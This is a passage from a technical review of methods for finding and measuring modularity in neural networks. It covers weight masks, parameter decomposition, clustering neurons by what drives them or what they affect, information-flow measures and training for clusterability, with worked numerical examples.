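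In three of the main results, however, the trained networks did not differ significantly from the untrained ones. One was the result for counting shapes in ResNet50s trained on a rule that combined number and touching. The evidence for a separate "inside" or "number" part therefore has to come from the deletion test, and the result has to be stronger than the same test gives on an untrained network. Béna and Goodman ran a related check on their two-group network and found that the masks performed substantially better on trained weights than on random ones.

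The control doesn't make mask sizes meaningful. In one ResNet50, the masks for "touching" kept about 8 million of 19 million weights, or 42%. In another, trained on the same task from a different random start, they kept about 1 million of 26 million, or 4%. Lepori and colleagues tuned the mask settings, including the layer where masking began, separately for each network and sub-task, so the difference may come from the settings as much as from the networks.

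### From masks to parameter decomposition

A trained mask can isolate only a function the researcher thought to look for, and it can only keep or drop whole weights. Parameter decomposition, first proposed in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), removes both limits. It splits the weights into a sum of components and estimates which components the network needs for each input, without a separate dataset for each task.

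Suppose two neurons with activations a and b feed two neurons in the next layer. The first receives 3a + b and the second a + 3b. We can split the table of weights into two components:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first component computes a + b and sends twice that sum to both neurons. The second computes a − b and sends it unchanged to one neuron and with its sign reversed to the other. Both components use all four weights, so no on/off mask can separate them. Keeping only the first would mean multiplying the 3s by 2/3 and the 1s by 2, and keeping only the second would mean multiplying the 3s by 1/3 and the 1s by −1.

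These are the adjustments Csordás and colleagues ruled out so that a mask couldn't build something new. Parameter decomposition needs other safeguards: its components must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple.

The 2025 version was too expensive for anything but very small networks, because every component was as large as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many components each input would use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, solved both problems. They built the weights from subcomponents that each read one direction and write one direction, like the two above. A small trained function then estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g for the current input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). The method multiplies the subcomponent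 by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can end up at any strength. If g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the subcomponent runs at 0.6 of its strength. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the estimates so that the network's output stays the same under these random cuts, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0.

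The main change from a trained mask is that unneeded parts get random strengths. A mask tests the network with every unneeded weight off at once, but here the output has to stay the same with any mixture of unneeded parts on, off or in between. In the earlier example, two neurons always have the same activation and feed a third through weights of 3 and −3. A mask can drop both weights without changing the output, so both look unnecessary. The stricter test counts both as needed, because dropping only one changes the output.

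*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a decomposition the test excludes. This decomposition would have a separate component for every training example, built to produce the right output for that example, and one leftover component to make the total match the original weights. With only the relevant component on, the output would always be correct, but the components would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The decomposition would fail the test because switching on the components for other examples would ruin the output.

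In small networks with known mechanisms, the random version recovered the right components, including in two cases that the original method had struggled with. On language models, random cuts were too weak a test, because a deliberate search could still find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that, when cut, made the output worse than random. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore includes such a search in training.

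### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert words to activations and back. The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

The decomposition avoids a weakness of some clustering methods, in which the number of groups found simply follows the number the researchers allow. When the researchers repeated it with between half and four times as many subcomponents allowed, the number active at least once per million words or word fragments stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

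Many subcomponents have narrow functions. In one text, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Deleting two subcomponents reduced this to 0.046 and raised the probability of other closing symbols. In another experiment, the researchers edited a single subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

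The reconstruction is still rough. With only the needed subcomponents switched on, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the error the original model had after 12% of its training. The decomposition is also far from passing its own test, which measures how much the model's predictions change when a search picks the worst combination of unneeded subcomponents. On a scale where 0 means no change, the result was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps.

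They argue that a perfect score would be the wrong goal. A network may hold many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. A search that removes all the negative noise and keeps all the positive noise would change the output even if the decomposition were correct. They are unsure how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging it by the deletions people actually want to make.

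Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely that earlier trained masks would survive partial or adversarial deletion, so they doubt that the subnetworks those masks identified match how the networks compute. Applying the same deletions to masks like those of Csordás and colleagues would test this prediction.

Parameter decomposition also assumes that a network is modular, in the sense that it doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. The training penalizes decompositions that need many subcomponents at once, so the figure of 205 depends partly on the strength of that penalty, just as the size of a mask depends on α.

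A commenter on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised a related worry, that the circuits most important for safety might be active on a large share of the text. One of the researchers replied that the method can find such parts. Two subcomponents that direct the model's attention to recent words are in use at more than 96% of positions. But the researcher conceded that the method would have trouble telling circuits apart if many in one layer were active everywhere.

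## Grouping neurons by what drives them or by what they affect

Unlike training a weight mask, clustering doesn't require a researcher to think of a sub-task first. It needs only a rule for how similar two neurons are. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested how much that rule matters in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They tried eight definitions of similarity. For each definition, they searched for the partition of a layer's neurons with the highest Q, which they computed on similarities between neurons instead of on weights. Upstream definitions treat two neurons as similar if the same inputs drive them, while downstream definitions treat them as similar if they affect the network's output in the same way. The upstream and downstream definitions divided the same neurons into largely different groups.

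### Four definitions of similarity

Covariance measures whether the activations of neurons i and j, written hᵢ and hⱼ, rise and fall together over K inputs:

S = | sum over inputs of (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean of hⱼ) | / (K − 1)

Input sensitivity measures whether small changes to the same pixels x would change both neurons. The term ∂h/∂x is the change in h per unit of change in x:

S = | sum over inputs and pixels of (∂hᵢ/∂x)(∂hⱼ/∂x) | / K

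Output sensitivity compares the effects of the two neurons on the network's outputs y, which for digit images are ten scores, one per digit:

S = | sum over inputs and outputs of (∂y/∂hᵢ)(∂y/∂hⱼ) | / K

The loss Hessian uses the loss L, the error that training reduces. It is large if changing one neuron alters how much the other affects the error:

S = | sum over inputs of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ | / K

Covariance and input sensitivity are upstream measures, and output sensitivity and the loss Hessian are downstream. A few neurons with very large activations could dominate any of these four, so each also has a normalized version, Sᵢⱼ / √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), which lies between 0 and 1, for a total of eight measures. For covariance, the normalized version is the absolute value of the correlation.

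The two families can group the same neurons differently. Suppose a network receives two unrelated positive numbers, a and b, and must output their sum and their difference. Neurons 1 and 2 each copy a, and neurons 3 and 4 each copy b. Neurons 1 and 3 feed the sum output, and neurons 2 and 4 feed the difference output. The upstream measures group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the downstream measures group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each partition has a Q of 0.5, the maximum for two groups, on the similarities that produced it, and −0.5 on the other family's.

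Both partitions are correct, and they are useful for different purposes. The network represents a in neurons 1 and 2, but deleting this "a module" would break both outputs. Removing addition while keeping subtraction requires deleting neurons 1 and 3.

### Lipson's definition of a module

The Hessian measure comes from a definition by the engineer Hod Lipson, a co-author of the 2013 study on wiring cost. His 2007 paper *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems* defines functional modularity as "the structural localization of function". To test a chunk of a system, one measures how much the system's performance depends on the elements of the chunk. If that dependence changes with things outside the chunk, the function is not localized there. A carburettor is a module because engineers can replace it with a newer design without affecting the rest of the engine.

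The mixed second derivative of the error with respect to two neurons' activations measures how much the effect of changing one depends on the other. If the error is (h₁ + h₂ − 1)², this derivative is 2. When h₁ is 0.5, for example, increasing it slightly lowers the error if h₂ is 0 and raises it if h₂ is 1. If the error is (h₁ − 1)² + (h₂ − 1)², the derivative is 0, because the effect of changing h₁ is the same whatever the value of h₂.

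Lipson proposed taking these derivatives over pairs of a system's parameters. Lange and colleagues took them over pairs of activations, which gives a measure of similarity between neurons.

### Eight measures on the same networks

Lange and colleagues first trained 270 networks on MNIST, nine for each of 30 training settings. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Nine settings varied a penalty on squared weights (L2), seven varied a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1), and 14 varied dropout from 5% to 70%. The researchers discarded the 21 networks with less than 80% accuracy. The published version adds networks with 256 neurons per layer and networks with five hidden layers, and compares each kind of network with untrained copies.

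Dropout raised Q more than either the L1 or the L2 penalty, most clearly on the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. The L2 penalty also raised Q, and the L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect. All four of their predictions were wrong to some degree. They had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons, the L2 penalty to do little, the L1 penalty to raise Q, and the eight measures to broadly agree.

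These results depended on network size. In the wide networks, dropout's lead over the penalties shrank greatly, and the L1 penalty began to raise the downstream scores, but a slightly stronger penalty ruined the network's accuracy. In the deep networks, dropout's lead on the upstream measures was even larger than in the original networks. Dropout raised upstream scores most in early layers and downstream scores most in late layers.

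Lange and colleagues compared the partitions themselves using a score that is near 0 when two partitions are unrelated and near 1 when one predicts the other. Partitions from the same family usually agreed well, and normalizing made little difference. Partitions from different families had little in common.

Many partitions can have nearly the same Q, so two measures could yield different partitions by chance even if both partitions would score well under both measures. To check for this, Lange and colleagues scored each measure's partition on the other measures' similarities, as with the −0.5 in the example above, and found the same split between the families.

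The agreement within each family is less impressive than the split between the families. The downstream measures already agreed in untrained networks, probably because they are mathematically related. In a ReLU network, a small change in a hidden layer changes the outputs in proportion, so the loss Hessian is made of the same terms as output sensitivity, with a weighting that depends on the loss. The upstream measures agreed only after training, and hardly at all when regularization was weak. Training also brought the two families slightly closer together, and they might align better in larger models with more structured tasks, according to Lange and colleagues. Lange and colleagues also doubt that MNIST has a meaningful modular solution, so the experiment can't show which family is better at finding true modules.

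### Why dropout raises the score

Q can rise because a layer splits into more groups or because the existing groups become more distinct. Dropout barely changed the number of groups, which was rarely above six, so it must have made them more distinct. For example, if four neurons form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 between neurons from different pairs, Q is 0.10. Raising the similarity within pairs to 0.95 doubles Q to 0.20 without changing the pairs.

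Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the neurons in a group behave like near-copies, perhaps so that when one is off, another can supply the same information. They suggest this may also explain why Filan and colleagues found networks trained with dropout more clusterable by their weights.

Copies can produce a high Q without any division of labour. A layer of six neurons with mutually uncorrelated activations has no similarities to cluster. Replacing each neuron with ten copies and dividing their outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but the layer now has six perfect groups and a Q of 0.83. Lipson distinguishes modularity from regularity, which includes repetition. A repeated pattern may hint at a module but does not prove that there is one.

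Independent work supports the copying explanation. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, showed mathematically that dropout in the last hidden layer adds, on average, a penalty to a squared-error loss:

R = (1 − p)/(2np) × sum over inputs and neurons of (neuron's contribution to the output)²

Here p is the probability of keeping a neuron and n is the number of training inputs. Suppose two neurons must together produce 2 on one input and 4 on another. If each neuron handles one input, the squared contributions add up to 4 + 16 = 20. If each neuron instead produces 1 on the first input and 2 on the second, they add up to 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10. The penalty is therefore lower when the two neurons do the same thing than when each specialises in one input.

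Zhang and Xu also found this in trained networks. They gave a network of 1,000 hidden neurons initial weights that ordinary training barely changes. With dropout, the neurons' incoming weights lined up in a few directions, so many neurons responded to the same thing. The noise from training on two examples at a time did not have this effect. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, dropout lowered the share of neurons with distinct incoming weights in the examined layers. However, dropout did not align the weights in a network trained on a single data point.

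I think copying best explains the higher Q, but dropout probably has other effects too. Csordás and colleagues found that a small image classifier trained with dropout relied more on weights specific to one class, which copying alone would not predict. Hod and colleagues found that clusters in networks trained without dropout were still more important than expected by chance, so some clustering occurs without copies from dropout.

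Lange and colleagues warn that their score is "only a quantitative proxy for truly modular design principles". They also question whether Q's chance term, which assumes that edges could fall between any nodes, suits similarities. Correlations, for instance, constrain each other. If neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Some grouping is therefore built into any table of correlations, and the untrained networks are a better baseline than the chance term.

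### Inputs and effects in language models

Researchers have since found a similar split in language models, mostly by studying the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People usually label a feature by the text that activates it.

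In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested whether such labels predict what a feature does. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each feature, they listed the 20 words or word fragments that it would promote if it fed straight into the model's output. The input score is the share of the words that activate the feature most that are also on this list. The output score measures how much more strongly the model predicts a word from the list when the feature is amplified.

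Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and in the last third the reverse was true. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

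The distinction is useful for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push a model's text towards a topic. Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and report nearly three times the score that earlier researchers got on a standard benchmark with the same kind of features. The gain over their own unfiltered run was smaller, at about 1.9 times the score in layer 20 and 1.2 times in layer 31. The input and output scores depend on the same list of words, so a feature that matters only through its effect on later layers can score low on both, as features in the middle layers tended to.

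In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features rather than scoring them one at a time. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as questions about a country's capital and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the words of the prompt. They then dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a candidate module.

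This upstream method produced many groups that had little effect on the model's answer. When Deng and colleagues ablated each group in turn, typically only two or three per prompt had a large effect. Labels based on activating text were also unreliable, since none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. The researchers therefore chose groups partly by the effect of ablating them. After this selection, replacing one country's group with another's made the model answer for the wrong country 96% of the time. Swapping verb groups in the same way worked only 48% of the time.

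Shilov and colleagues compared the two approaches in Llama-3.1-8B. In each version of their method, they picked the five highest-scoring neurons per layer for each prompt and grouped neurons that they often picked together, varying only the score. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction, and if keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in at least one of its layers preserved the prediction.

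| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × effect on the prediction | 9.94% |
| Effect on the prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone (three versions) | 2.5–2.7% |
| Groups from the first row, with members shuffled | 2.91% |

The test measures effects, which favours methods that select neurons by their effects. Still, groups based on activation alone did no better than shuffled ones. Most prompts were not explained by any version.

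Neurons grouped by effect can still be redundant. One group that Shilov and colleagues identified has six neurons that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". In the group's six layers, they kept only these neurons and a few others that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. They then removed the six in every combination and measured the change in the model's predictions, where 0 means no change. The change was 4.56 with all six removed, but only 0.06 to 0.07 with any one removed, about the same as with all six in place. Keeping only the strongest of the six gave 0.68, and keeping it with one particular partner gave 0.07.

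The six neurons seem to promote the same outcome, and most of them can replace one another. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37. Both groups passed the same test, so a researcher has to ablate the members separately to find out whether a group contains several different parts or several versions of one part.

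## Measuring modularity by the information parts exchange

Weights and correlations don't show how much information one part of a network receives from another. In Béna and Goodman's network, 1% of the possible cross-connections was enough for each group to send the other its complete answer. Conversely, many strong connections can carry little information. A neuron may have a hundred strong incoming weights but respond only to whether the weighted sum of its incoming signals is above zero. If the sum is above zero for half of all inputs, the neuron receives 1 bit of information, and if it is above zero for nine inputs in ten, the neuron receives 0.47 bits. A measure in bits would count the information transmitted instead of the number or strength of the connections.

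*Selection Theorems* (McDougall, 2022) collects posts from a research project on modularity that began at AI Safety Camp. In one of them, from July 2022, Callum McDougall, Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq propose measuring modularity by the information that modules exchange. They argue that a modularity score should be relative to a partition of the network, and that the natural partition is the one that scores highest. The score should also depend on the information that flows through the network, so a neuron that never fires should not affect it. This rules out scores computed from the weights alone. On their account, a perfectly modular network is one whose modules exchange no information.

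### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the value of one variable reveals about another:

I(B;C) = sum over b and c of P(b, c) × log₂ [ P(b, c) / (P(b) P(c)) ]

Here P(b, c) is the share of inputs on which neuron B has the value b and neuron C has the value c. Suppose each neuron is on for half of the inputs. If the two neurons are independent, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0 bits. The mutual information is 1 bit if they always match and 0.19 bits if they match on three-quarters of the inputs.

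Polani, Dauscher and Uthmann, in *On a Quantitative Measure for Modularity Based on Information Theory*, used mutual information to measure the coupling between two parts of a system. Their example has four on/off variables in two pairs, which influence one another at random until they settle. The pairs share 1 bit if they always settle in the same state, 00 or 11, and none if each settles in 00 or 11 independently. In 100,000 simulated runs for different strengths of the links between pairs, the shared information rose smoothly from near 0 to near 1 bit as those links became as strong as the links within pairs. With weak links between pairs, wrongly dividing the system into groups with one variable from each pair gave almost 2 bits, so the correct partition had the lowest mutual information.

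Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and Mutual Information in Networks*, show that graph modularity Q and mutual information are "essentially the same", where the mutual information is between the two ends of a random edge. In the two triangles joined by a bridge, knowing which triangle one end is in gives 0.41 bits about which triangle the other end is in. This value depends only on where the edges are, and would be the same if no signal ever passed along them.

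### Why shared information is not exchanged information

Nothing outside Polani and colleagues' pairs influenced them. In a neural network, all the parts depend on the same input, which is enough to give them mutual information. McDougall and colleagues imagine a network that counts the ducks in an image and, separately, the shadows. Even if the two computations never interact, their results will be related, because ducks cast shadows. If a duck neuron and a shadow neuron match on three-quarters of the images, they have 0.19 bits of mutual information even though neither passed any information to the other.

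Subtracting the information that both neurons share with the input doesn't help, because the result is always 0 in a network without random noise. Such a network computes every activation from the input by a fixed rule, so the input A determines both B and C, and all their mutual information is also shared with A. A result of 0 is correct for the ducks and shadows, but wrong where one neuron really depends on another. Suppose the input is 12, B divides it by 3 and sends 4 to C, and C adds this to the input to get 16. C uses B's output, but the corrected measure is 0, just as it would be if C didn't use it.

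A useful measure has to treat B's message as uncertain even though the input determines it, because C could have computed B's value from the input but did not. Similarly, someone who knows a large number still learns something when told its prime factors.

### Setting the sender by hand

The proposed solution is to change B's activation by hand and see whether C responds. A researcher first runs the network normally and records how often B takes each value. Then they run it again, but give B a value drawn from that record without regard to the current input. The proposed formula for the information that B sends to C is

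I(B→C) = sum over b and c of P(b) × P(c | do(B=b)) × log₂ [ P(c | do(B=b)) / P(c) ]

The term P(c | do(B=b)) is the probability that C has the value c when the researcher sets B to b. In the duck example, changing the duck neuron does not affect the shadow neuron, so this probability equals P(c) and the result is 0 bits. In the division example, changing B changes C, so the result is positive.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) credits Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani, the same Polani as above, with defining this kind of information flow in 2008, before the post. The two formulas differ only in that McDougall and colleagues divide by P(c), the frequency of c in normal running, while Ay and Polani divide by the average frequency of c under the interventions.

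This small difference can greatly change the result. Suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, B copies it, and C is 1 only if B and the input differ. Normally C is always 0. When B is set at random, C is 1 half the time, whichever value B has. The 2022 formula then divides by a probability of 0 and gives infinity. Ay and Polani's formula gives 0 bits, because knowing B alone doesn't help predict C. Neither result describes the network well, because flipping B flips C on every input.

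The measure that Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) propose in *Quantifying causal influences* gives 1 bit here. They treat a connection as a channel, replace its signal with an independent random draw, and measure how much the joint distribution of all the variables changes. Because this comparison keeps track of the input, it detects effects that cancel out on average. I think this measure is the better starting point for a modularity score.

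### From exchange to a score

The formula measures the exchange between two parts that someone has already chosen. To score a whole network, McDougall and colleagues suggest trying every division into two modules and measuring the information that the modules exchange in each. The division with the least exchange gives the modules, and the score is

score = average exchange over all divisions / smallest exchange

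In a network of four neurons, neuron 1 might send 1 bit to neuron 2 and 0.1 bits to neuron 4, while neuron 3 sends 1 bit to neuron 4. If we assume for simplicity that these amounts add up, separating neurons 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 cuts 0.1 bits, and the other two divisions into pairs cut 2.0 and 2.1 bits. The average of the three cuts is 1.4 bits, and dividing it by the smallest cut gives a score of 14. If the weak link carries 0.01 bits instead, the score rises to 134, and if it carries nothing, the score is undefined. The ratio is therefore least stable for networks that are closest to perfectly modular.

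Very unequal divisions cause a related problem. A single neuron can't exchange much information with the rest of the network, so the division with the smallest exchange will often split off one neuron. If a neuron never fires, it exchanges 0 bits with the rest and becomes a module, although the measure was meant to ignore dead neurons. McDougall and colleagues say that small groups need some weighting but don't specify which. Dividing each group's exchange by a total for the group, as the n-cut does, might work.

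McDougall and colleagues note that trying every division would be infeasible for a real network. They suggest estimating the average from a sample and searching for the minimum with a genetic algorithm, guided by a measure that takes less compute. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) gives a better search method for ordinary mutual information. It uses submodularity, a mathematical property of mutual information, to find the best two-way division without trying them all. The interventional version may not have this property.

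### Estimating the probabilities

A commenter on the post asked how anyone would estimate the probabilities for groups of neurons, since estimating a high-dimensional distribution is hard. The reply was that the probabilities are the frequencies over one pass through the training data, after sorting each activation into about ten ranges, so there is no hidden distribution to estimate.

That definition is coherent but fails for large groups. Twenty neurons with ten ranges each have 10²⁰ possible patterns, so almost every one of 60,000 training images will give each group a unique pattern. One group's pattern then identifies the image, which determines the other group's pattern. The mutual information between any two such groups is therefore about log₂ 60,000, or 15.9 bits, whether or not they work together. Interventions at least give 0 when one group has no effect on the other, but counting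 unique patterns doesn't distinguish slight effects from strong ones.

Mutual information can also be estimated without counting activation patterns. *Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning* (2020) divides a layer's neurons into groups that share as little mutual information as possible, using an estimator that doesn't require knowing the underlying distribution. A commenter suggested training a separate network to predict one part's activations from another's. Unless the researcher also intervenes on the network, both approaches measure only shared information, which two parts can have without exchanging any.

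### Which values to impose

McDougall and colleagues were least sure about which values to give the sender. They chose the values it normally takes, in their normal proportions. Suppose a neuron is on for one input in a thousand and completely controls another neuron. It then sends 0.011 bits, but would send 1 bit if it were on half the time. Janzing and colleagues call the first figure the factual influence and the second, the largest amount the connection could carry, the potential influence. They prefer the factual influence because rare values are hard to estimate from little data. The potential influence may be more relevant for isolating or removing a part that matters only in rare cases.

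Breaking the link between the sender and the input also creates combinations that never occur in normal use, such as an image without ducks and a duck neuron that is fully on. The receiver's response to these may reveal little about its usual behaviour. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises this objection to interventional measures in general, since an intervention perturbs the system, and proposes a measure of information flow without interventions. A commenter on the post suggested comparing the results on training data with those on random noise. If they agreed, the choice of distribution would matter less.

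McDougall and colleagues also did not know how to apply the formula to modules that span several layers and send information both ways, and they suspected that neurons were the wrong unit and that subspaces might be better.

### Has anyone computed it?

McDougall and colleagues said they had tested the formula only in a thought experiment with coin tosses, and no published study appears to have computed the full score for a trained network. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) uses Ay and Polani's version of the formula to measure how learned factors influence a classifier's output. In that study, nothing else influences the factors, so the result equals ordinary mutual information, and the difficulty that motivated the 2022 proposal doesn't arise.

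A reader of the sequence tried a simpler measure. They trained networks to add two handwritten digits shown side by side, then replaced one digit and measured how much the activations changed relative to their size. In a modular network, the activations of the neurons that handle the other digit should not change. The change was about 0.68 after ordinary training and 0.55 when the task kept switching between different weighted sums of the digits, over about four runs each. The reader was not satisfied with this as a measure of modularity, and it does not identify which neurons form a module.

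### Counting what crosses the border

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) later looked for a quantity with a similar meaning that is easier to compute. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from degeneracy, which means that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. If a network has three weights and its error is w₁², then w₂ and w₃ can take any value, so the network has two free directions. If the error is w₁²w₂² and both of these weights are 0, either one can change alone without raising the error, but not both at once. These two free directions interfere, so they count as only one.

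Free directions in two modules that don't interact can never interfere in this way, so the total number of free directions is the sum of the numbers in each module. Training tends to favour solutions with more freedom, so Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues infer that it should favour modular ones, all else equal. They acknowledge that there may be far more non-modular solutions.

They then estimate that the amount of freedom a connection between modules removes depends on log(w/√ε), where w is the connection's strength and ε is the largest error the researcher is willing to ignore. If √ε is 0.01, a connection of 0.1 counts as log(10) and a connection of 1 as log(100). Two connections of 0.1 through separate neurons therefore count as much as one connection of 1, whereas Q and n-cut would count them a fifth as much. Connections below 0.01 don't count at all.

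These logarithms can be read as bits. A connection of strength 0.1 that the next module can resolve in steps of 0.01 has ten distinguishable levels, or 3.3 bits, and two such connections carry as much information as one with a hundred levels. The proposed module search minimises the sum of these logarithms across the borders between modules. It assumes that the connections are independent, which Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues expect to be rare in practice.

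Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version of this approach. They replaced neurons with directions in activation space, chosen so that each direction should affect few directions in the next layer, and measured how strongly each direction influenced those in the next layer on real data. They wanted to find modules connected to the rest of the network through few nodes. This took too much computation, so they instead took logarithms of the influences and searched for the partition with the highest modularity score, Q.

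The researchers tested the method on small transformers that add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, a task for which the expected modules are known. Such networks solve the task with waves of several frequencies, so each frequency should form a module. In the clearest of five networks, the modules mostly matched the frequencies after the researchers adjusted the setting for module size. The other networks gave less clear results, and the researchers concluded that the search for modules did not work reliably. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions with a limited rise in prediction error, but the remaining interactions were still too dense to interpret.

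### Redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information gives one number for each pair of parts, but two parts can hold information in different ways. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information two sources give about a target into four amounts. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines redundant information as available from either source, unique information (one amount for each source) as available from that source only, and synergistic information as available only from both together. If two neurons copy the same bit and the target is that bit, they hold 1 bit of redundant information. If the target is 1 only when two unrelated bits differ, neither bit reveals anything about the target alone, but together they hold 1 bit of synergistic information.

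This distinction matters when isolating or removing parts. Redundant parts can replace one another, so ablating one may have no visible effect, as with the six neurons in Llama that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel. Synergistic parts can't be understood one at a time, however little mutual information they share. In the example of the two differing bits, putting them in separate modules would look perfect by this measure, because their mutual information is 0.

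Ordinary information measures supply only three equations for the four amounts, one each for what the first source reveals about the target, what the second reveals and what both reveal together. The decomposition therefore needs an extra definition. One common choice defines synergy as the total information minus the smallest total possible when each source keeps the same relation to the target.

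*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies a related method to pairs of attention heads in several language models, including Gemma 3 4B. The researchers recorded the heads while the models processed prompts from six kinds of cognitive task, ranked each head by its average synergy and redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), this pattern is absent in untrained networks, and ablating synergistic heads hurts performance on complex tasks disproportionately more than ablating redundant ones.

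The ablations are better evidence than the ranking, because any network would have some heads at the top of such a ranking. But synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so comparing them with redundant heads partly compares layers of different depth. The method also covers only pairs of heads, because the number of terms grows from 4 with two sources to 7,579 with five. It observes the heads without intervening on them, so it can't distinguish two heads that exchange information from two heads that process the same text.

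*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) tested groups of three heads in early layers of models including GPT-2 and BERT and found that every group was redundant. This agrees with the finding that synergy peaks in the middle layers. However, nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer had a mutual information of 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. This is the highest value a count-based estimate can reach with 500 samples, and it occurs when each sample produces a unique pattern. If the researchers used 500 samples, the uniform redundancy may come from the estimator and not from BERT.

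## Training networks to score well on clusterability

Ordinary training leaves networks only slightly more modular than chance, so some researchers have added a modularity score to the training objective. Golechha and colleagues did this with image classifiers and language models, then ablated the resulting groups of neurons to see whether they did different jobs. The scores rose almost to the maximum, but the groups were no more specialized than those in ordinary networks.

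### The score and the penalty

To work as a training target, a score has to be cheap to compute and change smoothly with the weights. Golechha and colleagues take the matrix of weights between two layers and divide the neurons on each side into k groups, pairing each input group with an output group. Their clusterability is

C = sum of squared weights within paired groups / sum of all squared weights

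For the matrix [3 1; 1 3], C is 18/20 = 0.9 if the two neurons joined by each 3 are grouped together. If the k groups are equal in size, 1/k of the connections lie inside them, so a random arrangement of weights scores about 1/k. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 0.6 with two groups, which is not far above the chance level of about 0.5.

Squaring the weights makes a network look more separated than it is when many small weights connect different groups. Suppose a weight matrix connects two layers of 64 neurons, each split into four equal groups, with weights of 1 within groups and 0.1 between them. The 1,024 weights within groups and 3,072 between them give a C of 0.97, but 23% of the total absolute weight is between groups.

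The training objective is

L = prediction error − λ × C

with one C term for each weight matrix that the researchers want to make modular. They use λ = 40 in the main text and 20 in their list of settings, and report that the exact value made little difference. Either value is large. An untrained classifier with ten classes has a prediction error of about 2.3, while raising C from 0.25 to 0.99 lowers L by about 30 when λ is 40.

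The C term shrinks each weight between groups at a rate proportional to its size, like an L2 penalty applied only to those weights. Large weights between groups therefore shrink quickly, while small ones may never reach zero.

Golechha and colleagues tried choosing the groups by spectral clustering, but its small advantage disappeared during training, so they divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. This is harmless in an untrained network, because the order of neurons in a hidden layer has no meaning and training can fit the functions to the blocks. A pretrained language model already has functions spread across its neurons, so training it with the same arbitrary blocks has to reorganize those functions.

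### What the networks reached

A small network can reach a high C without losing much accuracy. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), a forerunner to the 2025 paper, reports a clusterability of 0.99 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with performance similar to that of the original networks. Golechha and colleagues withdrew this preprint in July 2025, a day after posting a revised version of the 2025 paper. The 2025 paper reports that the modular network is more than 95% accurate on every CIFAR-10 class. That is high for a network with a single small convolutional layer, and the figure may be for training images.

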